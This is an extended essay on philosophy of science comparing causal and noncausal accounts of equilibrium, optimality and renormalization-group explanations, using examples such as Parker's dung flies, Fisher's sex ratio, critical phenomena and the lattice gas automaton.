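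In the later paper, Rice connects explanation with expectation, saying that the optimization assumptions show why we should expect the population to reach the optimum. Târziu thinks this is backwards, because we infer that the assumptions were right from finding the population at the optimum. But both can be true, just as rain explains why a street is wet even to someone who learned that it rained by seeing the street. Târziu's more serious objection is that any reliable predictive model gives us reason to expect what it predicts, so expectation can't distinguish explanations from mere predictions. Rice accepts that a reason to expect an outcome isn't sufficient to explain it.

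Rice's fuller answer is a counterfactual theory of explanation. He takes from Woodward the idea that an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if other things had been different, but he drops the requirement that we could bring about those differences by an intervention. He also requires an explanation to show what the outcome does *not* depend on, an idea he takes from Batterman's work on physics. In the 2022 reply, he limits this requirement to features that the context makes relevant, and says that an explanation has to show that they make no difference but needn't always show why. Parker's model fits the theory well. The flies' copulation time depends on how long it takes to find and guard a female, and if the optimization assumption is right, it doesn't depend on how long their distant ancestors copulated.

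Without the requirement about interventions, however, the theory may let in too much. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, in the form

transistors per chip = 2^((year − 1975)/1.5).

The formula gives 1 transistor for 1975 and 1,024 for 1990. We can use it to work out how the number would have differed if the year had been different, but the date doesn't explain why chips have so many transistors. Woodward can exclude this case because nobody can change the number of transistors just by changing the date. Khalifa and colleagues argue that theories like Rice's lack a replacement for this test that excludes such cases and still admits every noncausal explanation.

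The same problem arises within Parker's model, which allows inference in both directions, like the equation for the flagpole and its shadow. Anyone who knew the illustrative curve and saw flies copulating for 41 minutes could work out that searching and guarding took 156 minutes, but copulation time doesn't explain why females are hard to find. On an interventionist account, it doesn't explain this because making males stop after 33 minutes would not reduce the search and guarding time to 80 minutes.

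Rice suggests that much of this asymmetry comes from what an audience wants explained. But copulation time would not explain why searching takes so long, even to an audience that wanted to know. The asymmetry seems to arise because search time affects copulation time and not the reverse. Rice can keep the trade-off as a noncausal part of the explanation, but he may need causes to say why the explanation runs in that direction.

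In a later paper, *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity* (2021), Rice and Yasha Rohwer argue that no single feature is necessary for every explanation, not even information about counterfactuals. They hold that several different sets of features are each sufficient. One set covers equilibrium explanations, which make the outcome expected, appeal to structural features such as constraints and trade-offs, and show what the outcome depends on. This set would exclude Moore's law, since a date is neither a constraint nor a trade-off. It wouldn't obviously exclude running Parker's model backwards, because the same trade-off appears in both directions.

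Reviewers of the 2021 book also asked how much counterfactual information is enough. D'Alessandro's review, *Leveraging Distortions*, considers Rice's discussion of a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, residents of two groups live on a grid, and a mild preference for neighbors from their own group quickly produces segregation. Rice holds that the model helps us understand segregation but falls well short of a complete explanation of why any actual city is segregated, because it supplies too little counterfactual information. D'Alessandro replies that an explanation can be useful without being complete, and that some very simple models Rice does accept are also incomplete. Rice can't object that Schelling's model omits the city's actual causal history, since he denies that explanations need one. D'Alessandro adds that the book seldom quotes scientists calling its example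 models explanatory, so readers who don't share Rice's judgments have little reason to change their minds.

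## Potochnik and the causal reading of optimality models

Optimality models leave out most of genetics. Parker's model of the dung flies, for example, needs only the assumption that males copulate for about as long as their fathers did. In 1979 the biologist Richard Lewontin argued that such models are a shortcut. He wanted a theory that could predict a population's trajectory mechanically, and he thought biologists should replace optimality models with genetic ones whenever they could. In *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, Potochnik (2007) disagreed. She reads an optimality model as a causal explanation that isolates one cause, natural selection, and she argues that adding the genetics can make the explanation worse.

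### What the genes would add

The causes of a trait's spread through a population include the population's genes, environment, size, inbreeding and migration, and the way its members develop, and nobody lists them all. Potochnik thinks the best explanation represents the causes the inquirer wants to understand, meets a minimum standard of adequacy, and is otherwise as general as possible. She compares only models that are accurate enough, so the question is which explains best, not which to believe.

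Her example is the number of eggs that birds lay, which increases from the equator toward the poles. The ornithologist N. P. Ashmole explained this by seasonal changes in food. Food in the lean season limits how many adults survive to breed, and the extra food in the breeding season limits how many young they can raise. Suppose that winter food supports 100 birds in each of two forests, one tropical and one northern. If the tropical forest can feed 150 birds in summer, there is food for 50 young, or one per pair. If the northern forest can feed 500, there is food for 400 young, or eight per pair. Selection favors the clutch that leaves the most surviving young, so northern birds should lay more eggs.

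This explanation leaves open how the birds came to lay larger clutches. Genes for large clutches may have spread in one species, while selection in another may have favored birds that adjust their clutch to the food around them. Potochnik thinks adding these details would obscure what the species have in common. The longer explanation would also apply to fewer populations, since it would require both the seasonal food supply and a particular set of genes. Rice complains in a note that on a view like Potochnik's, more generality always makes a model better. But Potochnik values generality only among explanations that are adequate and suit the inquirer's question, and she expects genetic models to be best for other questions.

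We can safely leave out the genes only if they don't affect where the population ends up. Potochnik relies on mathematical work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who showed that if selection on a trait stays constant for long enough, and many mutations arise in that time, the population approaches the optimum whatever its genetic system, or a stable state if fitness depends on what others do. The result doesn't hold over short periods or when the environment keeps changing what is fittest.

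Sickle-cell disease is a case where the genes do matter. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are better protected against malaria than people with none, but people with two copies become seriously ill. Where malaria is common, a population in which everyone had one copy would do best. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half their children have one copy, while a quarter have none and a quarter have two. An optimality model which assumed that children are like their parents would predict a population in which everyone has one copy, and such a population can't stay that way.

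Lewontin and Potochnik are therefore partly trying to explain different things. We need the genetics, as Lewontin said, to explain how a population changes from one generation to the next, but we may not need it to explain where the population ends up after a very long time under steady selection. Lewontin's position is stronger than this division suggests, because we may need some genetics to find out which situation a population is in.

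### What an explanation can't leave out

An inquirer's interests can't be the only test, or people could explain an event by whichever of its causes they happened to study. Potochnik therefore adds two conditions. Let *E* be the event, *C* all the causes that influenced it, and *X* the causes that the explanation cites. Let *K* be any cause in *C*, or any combination of them. An adequate explanation satisfies both

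Pr(*E* | *X*) ≈ Pr(*E* | *C*)

and

Pr(*E* | *X* and *K*) ≈ Pr(*E* | *X*), for every *K*.

For an explanation to be adequate, the causes it cites must make the event about as probable as all its causes together do, and adding any omitted cause must barely change that probability. Potochnik describes a population in which selection favors one trait, but the members have another because the favored variant never arose. The actual trait is improbable given selection alone but probable given all the causes, so an explanation that cites only selection is inadequate.

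The condition about omitted causes is stricter than the one about the total. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik illustrates this with a kitchen light. She flips the switch, but nothing happens because a breaker has tripped. She resets it in the basement, and the light comes on. Flipping the switch makes that outcome likely, and so does the whole history. But adding the tripped breaker without the reset makes it very unlikely, so the switch isn't an adequate explanation by itself. In this later paper she keeps only the condition about omitted causes, because it implies the other when *K* is all the causes at once.

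Hamilton's mosquitoes may be a biological example. Suppose that a mutant Y chromosome began to turn a population all male, and a second mutation then disabled it. The present even sex ratio is probable given Fisher's account or the full history, but improbable given the mutant Y alone. To explain the even ratio in this population, we would have to include the second mutation, or at least the fact that nothing was still interfering with inheritance.

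The same condition determines how much an explanation must include about a system's starting point. If the lines in Sober's diagram of two traits are swapped, each trait is fitter when common, and a population may end up entirely B. If every starting share was equally likely, the two lines give this outcome a probability of one half. Learning that A started at 40 percent raises the probability to almost one, so the lines alone don't adequately explain the outcome. Learning only that A started below 50 percent raises it just as much, so the explanation can omit the exact figure.

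Potochnik also allows an explanation to take account of a cause without describing it. For example, a model may assume that a successful strategy spreads in proportion to its success. This is false of traits that depend on genes, but the assumption can stand in for the genes if their actual effect is similar. The condition is therefore easier to meet than it first appears. The model's assumptions are also part of the explanation, so we have to check them as carefully as the causes it describes.

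### Causal patterns and the inquirer's interests

In the later paper, Potochnik argues that an explanation should depict a *causal pattern*, which is a dependence together with its scope, the range of circumstances in which it holds. For example, a drink's temperature depends on the temperature of the room. A detailed account of how one cup of coffee cooled may give this dependence but not its scope, because it doesn't show which details could have been different. An equilibrium explanation gives both. A causal pattern can have exceptions. The ideal gas law omits the size of the molecules and the forces between them, so it fails when either is too large, but it can still explain the pressure of an ordinary gas.

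One event can belong to several patterns. Harris sparrows in the same flock vary from pale to dark, and dark birds almost always drive pale ones from food. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained the variation with a model in which "hawks" fight for food and "doves" give way. If the food is worth *V* and an injury costs *D*, two hawks each get (*V* − *D*)/2 on average, a hawk meeting a dove gets *V*, a dove meeting a hawk gets nothing, and two doves get *V*/2 each. When an injury costs more than the food is worth, hawks and doves do equally well if the share of hawks is

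*V*/*D*.

If the food is worth 2 and an injury takes away 6, a third of the flock should be dark. With more dark birds than that, fights become so common that pale birds do better, and with fewer, dark birds do better.

A biologist who studies development might explain the same variation differently. If birds with the same genes can grow up pale or dark, the explanation might be that the makeup of the flock affects which color they develop. Potochnik holds that both explanations answer the question of why the flock isn't all one shade, and that the choice between them depends on the research program. Some philosophers would say that the biologists are explaining different facts, one about how the trait evolved and the other about how it develops. She replies that this distinction only directs attention to different parts of the same fact's causal history.

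Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, looks for a principle that depends less on who is asking and explains why scientists cite only a few of an event's causes, which they don't choose at random. The sparrow example seems to support Potochnik, since it is hard to see how a principle could settle which of the two explanations is better without considering what the biologist wants to know. But Potochnik's view makes the best explanation relative to a research program, so it can't show that Lewontin was wrong to prefer genetic models for his own purposes, only that biologists with other purposes needn't follow him.

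### Other ways of finding the causes

Strevens arrives at a causal explanation by removing detail. He starts with all the physical influences from which an event follows, then drops or makes less specific whatever the event didn't depend on, such as the ball's exact point of release. In a passage Pendergraft quotes, Strevens says the result still describes "this very token process, but at an extremely abstract level".

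Strevens also requires that the processes covered by one explanation be similar in their underlying physics. Otherwise we could explain a broken bottle by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom had hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Potochnik about the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. Lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies, so on Strevens's account the equations alone don't explain very deeply. Yet the scientists who use them seem satisfied. Strevens lets scientists leave such details in a black box but thinks including them would deepen the explanation. If the details are the genetics left out of an optimality model, this seems to put him closer to Lewontin than to Potochnik.

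For Woodward, the causes include anything in the structure that would shift the equilibrium if changed, such as the resources needed to raise a son in Fisher's account. Jaakko Kuorikoski developed this view into a fuller defense of equilibrium explanations as causal. But in a passage that Potochnik quotes, he describes the dependence in these models as "constitutive", holding between a system's properties and their causal basis rather than between successive events. A diamond's hardness, for example, depends in this way on how its atoms are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally regard constitution as noncausal.

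If someone turns up the heating from 70 to 75 degrees, the temperature at which the coffee would settle changes at once, and the relation between the two does look constitutive. The heating also causes the coffee's actual temperature to change over the next few hours. Kuorikoski's description fits the equilibrium point, but we usually want to explain the coffee's actual temperature.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger discusses a further complication. Some equilibrium systems need one causal model when a variable can change freely and an incompatible one when somebody holds it fixed. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the water rises until it flows out as fast as it comes in. Narrowing the drain then makes the water deeper, but once the level settles again, the outflow is the same as before. So the drain seems to affect the depth but not the outflow. But if someone keeps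 the depth constant by adding or scooping out water, narrowing the drain does reduce the outflow. Interventionists can still call the equilibrium explanation causal, but they have to specify which variables can change freely.

Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, reject the causal reading. They discuss a model of how bacteria such as *Helicobacter pylori* persist in the human body for decades. In the model, host and microbe are in equilibrium at several levels, from signals between cells to the evolution of both species, and these equilibria support one another. They argue that this mathematical structure explains the persistence and makes the association between host and microbe robust to every possible intervention, leaving no role for causes. That seems too strong, since doctors routinely eliminate *H. pylori* with antibiotics.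 Robustness to many disturbances explains why we can leave out their history, but the signals between host and microbe, which the model represents as feedback, could still be causes.

Pendergraft requires less of an explanation than Strevens or Woodward do. It must "provide information about the causal factors that influenced whether or not that event occurred", but it needn't identify the actual causal process. Pendergraft separates information about where the system started from information about what forces acted on it, which Sober had placed on one scale. Fisher's account contains almost no information about the start but a good deal about the forces. Without information about the forces, we would learn only that populations somehow arrive at an even ratio, which explains nothing. In a note, Pendergraft reports that Sober has acknowledged in correspondence that his paper pointed the way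 to a causal reading.

This requirement doesn't imply that more causal detail is better. Pendergraft borrows the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's example of a fox eating a rabbit. We could explain the death by saying which fox caught the rabbit and when, or by saying that there were many foxes. The second explanation is more useful to anyone trying to protect rabbits, because if that fox hadn't caught the rabbit, another probably would have. So a causal theory can accept Rice's point that adding the route may make an explanation worse.

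### One equilibrium or several

These readings find the causes in the structure rather than the starting point, which is right when the system can reach only one equilibrium. If each of Sober's two traits is fitter when rare, changing the starting share of A doesn't change where the population ends up, so by Woodward's test the starting share isn't a cause of the final state.

When there are several stable equilibria, the starting point can be a cause of the outcome. If the lines are swapped again, with the same made-up numbers as before, a population that starts at 40 percent A goes to about 35, 29, 21 and 13 percent over the next four generations, and eventually loses A. If an experimenter adds enough A individuals at the beginning to raise the share to 60 percent, it goes to about 65, 71, 79 and 87 percent, and the population eventually loses B. Changing the starting share changes the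 outcome, so an explanation of why the population is all A rather than all B has to mention the starting share.

Disturbances along the way can also matter. Adding enough A individuals now would raise their share from 40 percent to 60. If the experimenter waits four generations, the share will have fallen to 13 percent, and the same number of newcomers may not bring it above half. The explanation then has to include when the newcomers arrived as well as how many there were.

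For example, each driver does best to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses, so driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable. That explains why nearly everyone in a country uses the same side, but not which side they use. Swedes drove on the left until September 3, 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right, where it has stayed. We need to know about the government's decision to explain why Swedes drive on the right rather than the left, but not to explain why they keep to the same side as each other.

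So even when a system has several equilibria, not every explanation of the outcome is historical. The structure still explains why the system is in one of its stable states rather than somewhere in between. History is needed to explain which stable state it is in, but only the part of that history that made a difference to which one it reached.

### What remains of the quarrel with Rice

Rice and Potochnik would both leave out the route to an outcome if it made no difference. They both want an explanation to show what the outcome depends on and how widely that dependence holds, and they let the inquirer's interests decide how much detail to include. Much of their disagreement is about whether to call this dependence causal.

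Some of Rice's arguments concern only the use of the word "causal". Rice takes a list of causal concepts from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, such as pushing, feeding and compressing, and observes that a trade-off between two averages is unlike any of them. Woodward can agree, since his account doesn't require causes to act in these ways. Rice also warns that if we keep widening the notion of causal explanation, calling an explanation causal will stop being informative. This is a reasonable worry about Pendergraft's requirement, which almost any explanation of an event could meet. It is less of a problem for Woodward, whose test excludes some explanations.

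The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of explanation that Woodward would exclude. In the first, nobody could change the explanatory factor, such as the number of dimensions of space. In the second, someone could change the factor, but its connection to the outcome is mathematical. For example, someone could move a bridge in Königsberg, but whether a walker can then cross every bridge exactly once follows from the arrangement by mathematics alone.

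An optimality explanation includes a mathematical step of this kind, which derives the best copulation time from the fertilization curve and the search time. But what the flies do also depends on inheritance. If copulation time weren't heritable, a shorter search time would change the optimum but not the flies' behavior. Rice's reading therefore fits the question of why 41 minutes is best, and Potochnik's fits the question of why flies copulate for about that long.

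The calculation would also be the same if something other than selection had led to the optimum. As Târziu reports, Rice pointed out in 2012 that economists use optimality models too, so omitting genetics can't be what defines them. This is a good objection to the claim that the calculation itself represents natural selection. But the calculation explains nothing without the optimization assumption, which in biology is usually about selection.

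Rice and Potochnik still disagree about the optimization assumption. Rice requires it to be accurate only about the population's general tendency to reach the optimum in the long run, not about any causal process. For Potochnik, an idealized assumption about inheritance takes account of a real cause as long as the details it omits would barely change the probability of the outcome. Her version has an advantage, because we can use it to tell when the assumption fails, as it does for the sickle-cell gene. Rice can identify such failures only by explaining what gives a population this tendency. For the dung flies, the explanation would be that males whose copulation time is closer to the optimum leave more offspring, who inherit their timing. It is hard to see how that could be true unless copulation time affects the number of offspring, which is a causal claim even if the trade-off behind it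 is not.

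## Batterman: explaining by showing that the details do not matter

Parker wanted to know why one species of fly copulates for about 36 minutes. The philosopher Robert Batterman asks instead why systems with quite different parts can behave alike. For example, water, xenon and some magnets all follow the same mathematical law close to a certain temperature, which is different for each. He holds that we explain this by showing that their differences don't affect the behavior they share.

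### Why different systems behave alike

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses rainbows to introduce the problem. The bows always have the same pattern of spacing and brightness, even though the drops vary in size and shape from one shower to the next. We might need to describe today's drops to explain the pattern in today's rainbow. But Batterman doubts that such explanations, even if we had one for every rainbow, would tell us why all rainbows have the same pattern.

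Deriving the same spacing for every shower shows that the spacings are the same, but not whether this is a coincidence. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, imagines a traveler in a country where the youngest child in every house sleeps with their head lower than their feet. One family says this makes the child taller, another says it makes the child cleverer, and a third says it keeps the child's head cool. Even if every family is right about its own reasons, the traveler will want to know why they all do the same thing, and can't tell what to expect at the next house.

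The explanandum is therefore why the systems behave alike rather than each in its own way.

### Adding random quantities

The simplest case of Batterman's kind of explanation comes from probability theory. One random quantity is the result of a bet on a coin toss, which wins or loses one dollar. Another is the time until the next call at a switchboard where calls arrive at random and the average wait is one minute, measured in minutes above or below that average. Both quantities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the bet has only two possible values, while most waits are a little shorter than average and a few are much longer.

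We can add two independent copies of either quantity and divide the sum by the square root of 2, then do the same with two independent copies of the result, and so on. After ten rounds, the result combines 1,024 of the original bets or waits.

To see what happens to the shape of the distribution, we can use its *cumulants*, a series of numbers that describe it. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth roughly how often extreme values occur compared with a bell curve. In a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. Adding two independent copies doubles every cumulant. Dividing the total by √2 then divides the *n*th cumulant by 2^(*n*/2). Each round therefore multiplies the *n*th cumulant by

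2 × 2^(−*n*/2) = 2^(1 − *n*/2),

a relation that *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) derives in full. For the variance, *n* is 2 and the factor is 1, so the variance stays the same. For the third cumulant the factor is about 0.71, and for the fourth it is one half. Ten rounds shrink the third cumulant 32-fold and the fourth 1,024-fold:

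| Rounds | Bet: third cumulant | Bet: fourth | Wait: third cumulant | Wait: fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Both distributions approach the same bell curve, and so does any other distribution with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and finite higher cumulants. The operation leaves the bell curve unchanged, which makes the curve a *fixed point*. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls the higher cumulants "irrelevant" in a technical sense. They affect the distribution at the start, but they shrink with each repetition and their effect dies out.

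Some features do matter. A distribution with a variance of 4 approaches a wider bell curve than one with a variance of 1. If the mean isn't zero, each round moves it further from zero. Jona-Lasinio (2000), in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, points out that distributions with infinite variance can have fixed points of their own. The copies also have to be independent. If the second bet always came out the same as the first, adding them would only double the stakes, and the result would never look like a bell curve.

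The choice of divisor also matters. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (2010) shows that if we divide by more than √2 each time, the whole distribution shrinks to a spike at zero, and if we divide by less, the variance keeps growing. If we looked only at the spike, we would conclude that the variance was irrelevant too. So a detail is irrelevant only to a particular kind of behavior at a particular scale.

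### Fluids and magnets near their critical points

In a sealed vessel, liquid water and water vapor can exist side by side, with the liquid denser than the vapor. As the vessel gets hotter, the two densities become more alike, and at the *critical point*, at about 374 degrees Celsius and a particular pressure, the difference disappears. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of about 31 degrees, and xenon of 17. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives the law that the densities follow just below the critical temperature *T*c. In terms of the difference between liquid and vapor, it is

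density difference ∝ ((*T*c − *T*)/*T*c)^β,

with β about 0.33. This means that moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the difference in density. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted measurements for eight fluids, each scaled by its own critical temperature and density, and they fell on a single curve.

The same exponent describes some systems that aren't fluids. A uniaxial magnet, whose magnetization lies along one axis, loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. Just below that temperature, its magnetization follows the law with the same β. The degree of order in certain alloys, whose two kinds of atom sit in a regular pattern when cold and at random when hot, follows it too.

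The bell curve can't explain this, because near a critical point the parts of a system are far from independent. The fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapor inside larger droplets, at every scale up to the size of the vessel, so even distant parts of it are correlated. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains that physicists then have to group and rescale the parts differently, and that the limit may not be a bell curve.

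They call the method *renormalization*. A common starting point is the Ising model, a very simple picture of a magnet as a grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Neighboring arrows tend to line up, while heat tends to disorder them. Renormalizing the model takes three steps:

1. Divide the grid into blocks and replace each block with one arrow, pointing the way most of the arrows in the block point. A grid of 81 arrows might become nine blocks of nine.
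2. Shrink the new grid so that its arrows are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Adjust the strengths of the interactions so that the new grid has the same large-scale behavior as the old one. This may require interactions between arrows that aren't neighbors, even if the first model had none.

The result is another model, which we can renormalize in turn. Repeating the steps traces a path through a space of possible models. The path is a series of less and less detailed descriptions of the magnet in one condition, not a process that the magnet undergoes.

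A fixed point is a model that these steps leave unchanged. If two models near it differ in some parameter, and repeating the steps shrinks the difference, physicists call the parameter irrelevant. The higher cumulants are an example. If the difference grows, they call the parameter relevant. All the models that approach the same fixed point form a *universality class*. The rates at which relevant differences grow near the fixed point determine exponents such as β, so every model in the class has the same exponents.

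According to Rodriguez, when interactions have a short range, the class usually depends only on the number of spatial dimensions and the number of components of the *order parameter*. The order parameter is the quantity that is zero on the disordered side of the transition and nonzero on the other. A difference in density, a magnetization along one axis and the degree of order in an alloy are all single numbers, so three-dimensional systems of these kinds belong to the same class. A two-dimensional magnet belongs to a different class, and in the Ising model its β is 1/8.

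Similar measurements don't prove that two systems belong to the same class. Batterman puts carbon dioxide, xenon and superfluid helium in one class, and reproduces figures published in 1971 in which β is 0.35 for the first two and 0.359 for superfluid helium. But Rodriguez puts superfluid helium in a different class. A match between numbers is weaker evidence than an understanding of what produces them, as with the dung flies, where two models could predict the same average.

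Temperature is a relevant parameter. A population approaches Fisher's sex ratio on its own, but a magnet doesn't approach its critical temperature unless someone heats or cools it. If the magnet is slightly below that temperature, renormalization first moves its description close to the fixed point and then away from it.

### How much has been proved

Strictly, only an infinite system at its critical temperature reaches the fixed point. Real samples of water are finite, and philosophers disagree about what this means for the explanation. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that the assumption of infinite size misrepresents the process that produces the transition, but that physicists need it to apply renormalization. He concludes that we can't justify such a model by saying that it misrepresents only what doesn't matter. *Explaining universality*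 argues instead that the explanation doesn't need infinite systems.

The random sums favor the second view. No finite number of rounds turns the coin bets into an exact bell curve, but after ten rounds the fourth cumulant is −0.002, and we can calculate it for any other number of rounds. The bets and the waits look alike after ten rounds because their remaining differences from the bell curve are small, and the infinite limit is a convenient summary of this. Batterman also says that renormalization explains real systems because large finite ones behave like their infinite counterparts near the critical point.

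Franklin raises the more practical problem that physicists who use the block method usually choose one model for each class, such as the Ising model, and calculate its exponents. They don't write down a model of water molecules and show that it approaches the same fixed point. Franklin therefore thinks they assume that water belongs to the class instead of explaining why it does. He prefers a second approach, which starts from a general equation for the order parameter and shows that the terms left out of the equation are irrelevant. Batterman replies that this equation already leaves out most of the differences between water and a magnet, so starting from it means assuming what we wanted to explain.

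Each seems to have found a gap in the other's preferred argument. Franklin acknowledges gaps in the second approach too, because nobody can in practice write down the equations that would represent all the details of each system. The argument that the details are irrelevant is therefore less complete for fluids than for random sums, where the factor 2^(1 − *n*/2) applies directly to the bets and the waits.

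### The lattice gas and the sex ratio

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) use these ideas to explain why we can learn about real systems from very unrealistic models. Their main example is the *lattice gas automaton*, in which particles move on a hexagonal grid, one step at a time, in one of six directions. When particles meet with zero total momentum, they turn by 60 degrees. These rules are almost the whole model, but the average motion of thousands of particles is much like the flow of a real fluid. In a pipe, for instance, the simulated fluid moves fastest in the middle and slows toward the walls in the same parabolic pattern as water.

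Real fluids have no grid, and their molecules can move in any direction. The lattice gas does share three features with them:

- *Locality*: each particle affects only those near it.
- *Conservation*: the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same.
- *Symmetry*: the fluid behaves in the same way in every direction.

Batterman and Rice reject the view, which many philosophers would accept, that the model explains how water flows because it represents these features correctly. They call this a "common features" account. They think we also need to know why these features are necessary for the flow, why the other differences between fluids don't matter, and why such different fluids have these features in common. They hold that renormalization answers all three questions, and that the model explains the flow because of these answers, not because it resembles the fluid.

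The shape of the grid shows why resemblance is a poor guide. Hexagonal and square grids look equally unlike water. But in a similar model on a square grid, with four directions of motion, the large-scale flow depends on the direction of the grid lines, unlike in water. With six directions, that dependence disappears when we average over many particles. We couldn't have known that a hexagonal grid was harmless and a square one wasn't without working out the large-scale behavior.

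Batterman and Rice treat Fisher's account of the sex ratio in the same way. Sheep and mule deer differ in many ways, but both have about as many males as females. According to the summary in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich 2018), the feature they share is that raising a son takes as many resources, on average, as raising a daughter. Batterman and Rice think that citing this feature isn't enough to explain the resemblance, because we also need to know why differences such as mating habits are irrelevant.

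Povich objects that they don't say what would take the place of renormalization in biology, since biologists don't group organisms into blocks and rescale them. But Fisher's argument already provides what they need. Since every offspring has exactly one father, changing who mates with whom doesn't change the average number of offspring per male, so it makes no difference whether a species forms pairs or harems.

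The argument also shows the limits of Fisher's class. Hamilton's species fall outside it, even if their sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, because brothers compete with one another for mates. For a population to belong to the class, its members must also find mates across the whole population.

### Lange's three objections

*On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange 2015) raises three objections to Batterman and Rice, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (McKenna 2021) defends them against all three.

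One objection is about asymmetry. The lattice gas and water belong to the same universality class. If this is why we can use the lattice gas to explain how water flows, we should also be able to use water to explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists don't explain a simple model's behavior by pointing to a complicated real fluid.

McKenna answers that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, and neither the lattice gas nor water explains that. The random sums support this answer. Adding coin bets produces a bell curve, and so does adding waiting times. Neither curve explains the other, but the factor that shrinks the higher cumulants explains both.

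This reply works, but Batterman and Rice set out to say what makes minimal models explanatory, and on McKenna's reading the model by itself doesn't explain anything. The model's use is mostly practical. Once we know that the Ising model and xenon are in the same class, we can calculate β for the model, which is easier, and apply the answer to xenon. Rodriguez distinguishes explaining why β is 0.33 in xenon, which we can do by saying which class xenon belongs to, from explaining why there is such a class. Only the second explanation needs renormalization, and it doesn't explain one system by another.

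Lange also argues that the account turns out to be a common features account, the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. If systems behave alike because they all approach the same fixed point, then approaching that fixed point is a feature they have in common. McKenna replies that an account can mention a common feature without being a common features account in Batterman and Rice's sense. An account of that kind specifies how accurate a model has to be and attributes the model's explanatory power to that accuracy. Knowing that two systems approach the same fixed point doesn't tell us which parts of a model have to be accurate.

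This is less convincing, because the analysis that finds the fixed point does identify which features a model has to get right. A model of xenon needs the right number of dimensions and the right kind of order parameter. A few shared features are enough to produce a certain behavior exactly when no other detail can prevent it while those features are present, so proving that the shared features are sufficient is the same task as proving that everything else is irrelevant. Franklin lists them as two ways of giving one kind of explanation, and much of this disagreement seems to be about which way of describing it is better.

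Batterman accepts that a good minimal model shares the most important features with its target, but he thinks the real question is why those features are the important ones. Lange's last objection is that he sees no reason an explanation has to answer that question. An explanation of fluid flow that relies on a symmetry isn't incomplete just because someone can ask where the symmetry comes from.

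Povich makes a similar point with apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. We don't need to know why apples and bowling balls are both round, and there may be no interesting answer. If we had to explain everything an explanation relies on, no explanation would be complete.

Lange and Povich are right about the last of Batterman and Rice's questions, why different systems share the features they do. Why momentum is conserved in water is a separate question from how its conservation affects the flow. But the other two questions are about how the features produce the behavior, and they are harder to set aside. "Because they are round" sounds complete because everyone already understands how roundness lets something roll, but hardly anyone can see why the number of dimensions should determine how quickly a magnet loses its magnetization.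 Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who said that if a large enough computer solved the basic equations and found this dependence, we would still have "no understanding of why this was the case".

In support of Batterman, Rodriguez notes that a pendulum, a weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit all obey the same equation when their oscillations are small. We can group them by that equation without knowing what they are made of. Physicists once grouped magnets and fluids in the same way. In 1895 Pierre Curie pointed out that magnetization varies with temperature near the transition much as the density of a fluid does near its critical point. Renormalization later used a model of interacting parts to give a reason to expect that other details of those parts wouldn't matter.

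McKenna's alternative defense is that without renormalization we couldn't tell whether the lattice gas resembles water by coincidence. That is true, but it concerns our grounds for trusting the model. An engineer may need test results before trusting an explanation of why a bridge fell, but those results aren't part of why it fell.

### Povich's alternative

Povich also objects that renormalization shows only *that* the details are irrelevant, not *why*. He compares this to discovering that the cerebellum apparently isn't needed for consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. We can know this without knowing the reason.

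The random sums show that renormalization can explain why many models end up in the same place. The third cumulant shrinks because adding two copies only doubles it, while dividing the sum by √2 reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. The variance stays the same because the addition doubles it and the division halves it. We can use this reasoning to predict which details will disappear and how quickly. Povich would be right if renormalization were only a matter of running a calculation on many models and seeing that they end up in the same place. He concedes in a note that the line between showing that something happens and showing why it happens is blurry for the lattice gas.

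His own proposal, like Rice's, is that an explanation represents what the outcome really depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. Renormalization is then a way of finding out what the outcome depends on, not a separate kind of explanation. The lattice gas explains because it correctly represents locality, conservation and symmetry. Liquid crystals lack one of these features, since their molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to point in one direction. The liquid therefore behaves differently in different directions, and the usual equations for fluids need extra terms. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, also treat explanations by renormalization as information about what depends on what.

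Povich's account is simpler than Batterman and Rice's and keeps most of what is right in theirs, since knowing what an outcome depends on includes knowing what it doesn't depend on. But it has the same weakness as Rice's counterfactual theory. Povich denies that a flagpole's shadow explains the pole's height because the height doesn't really depend on the shadow, and it is difficult to say what "really depends" means without appealing to causes.

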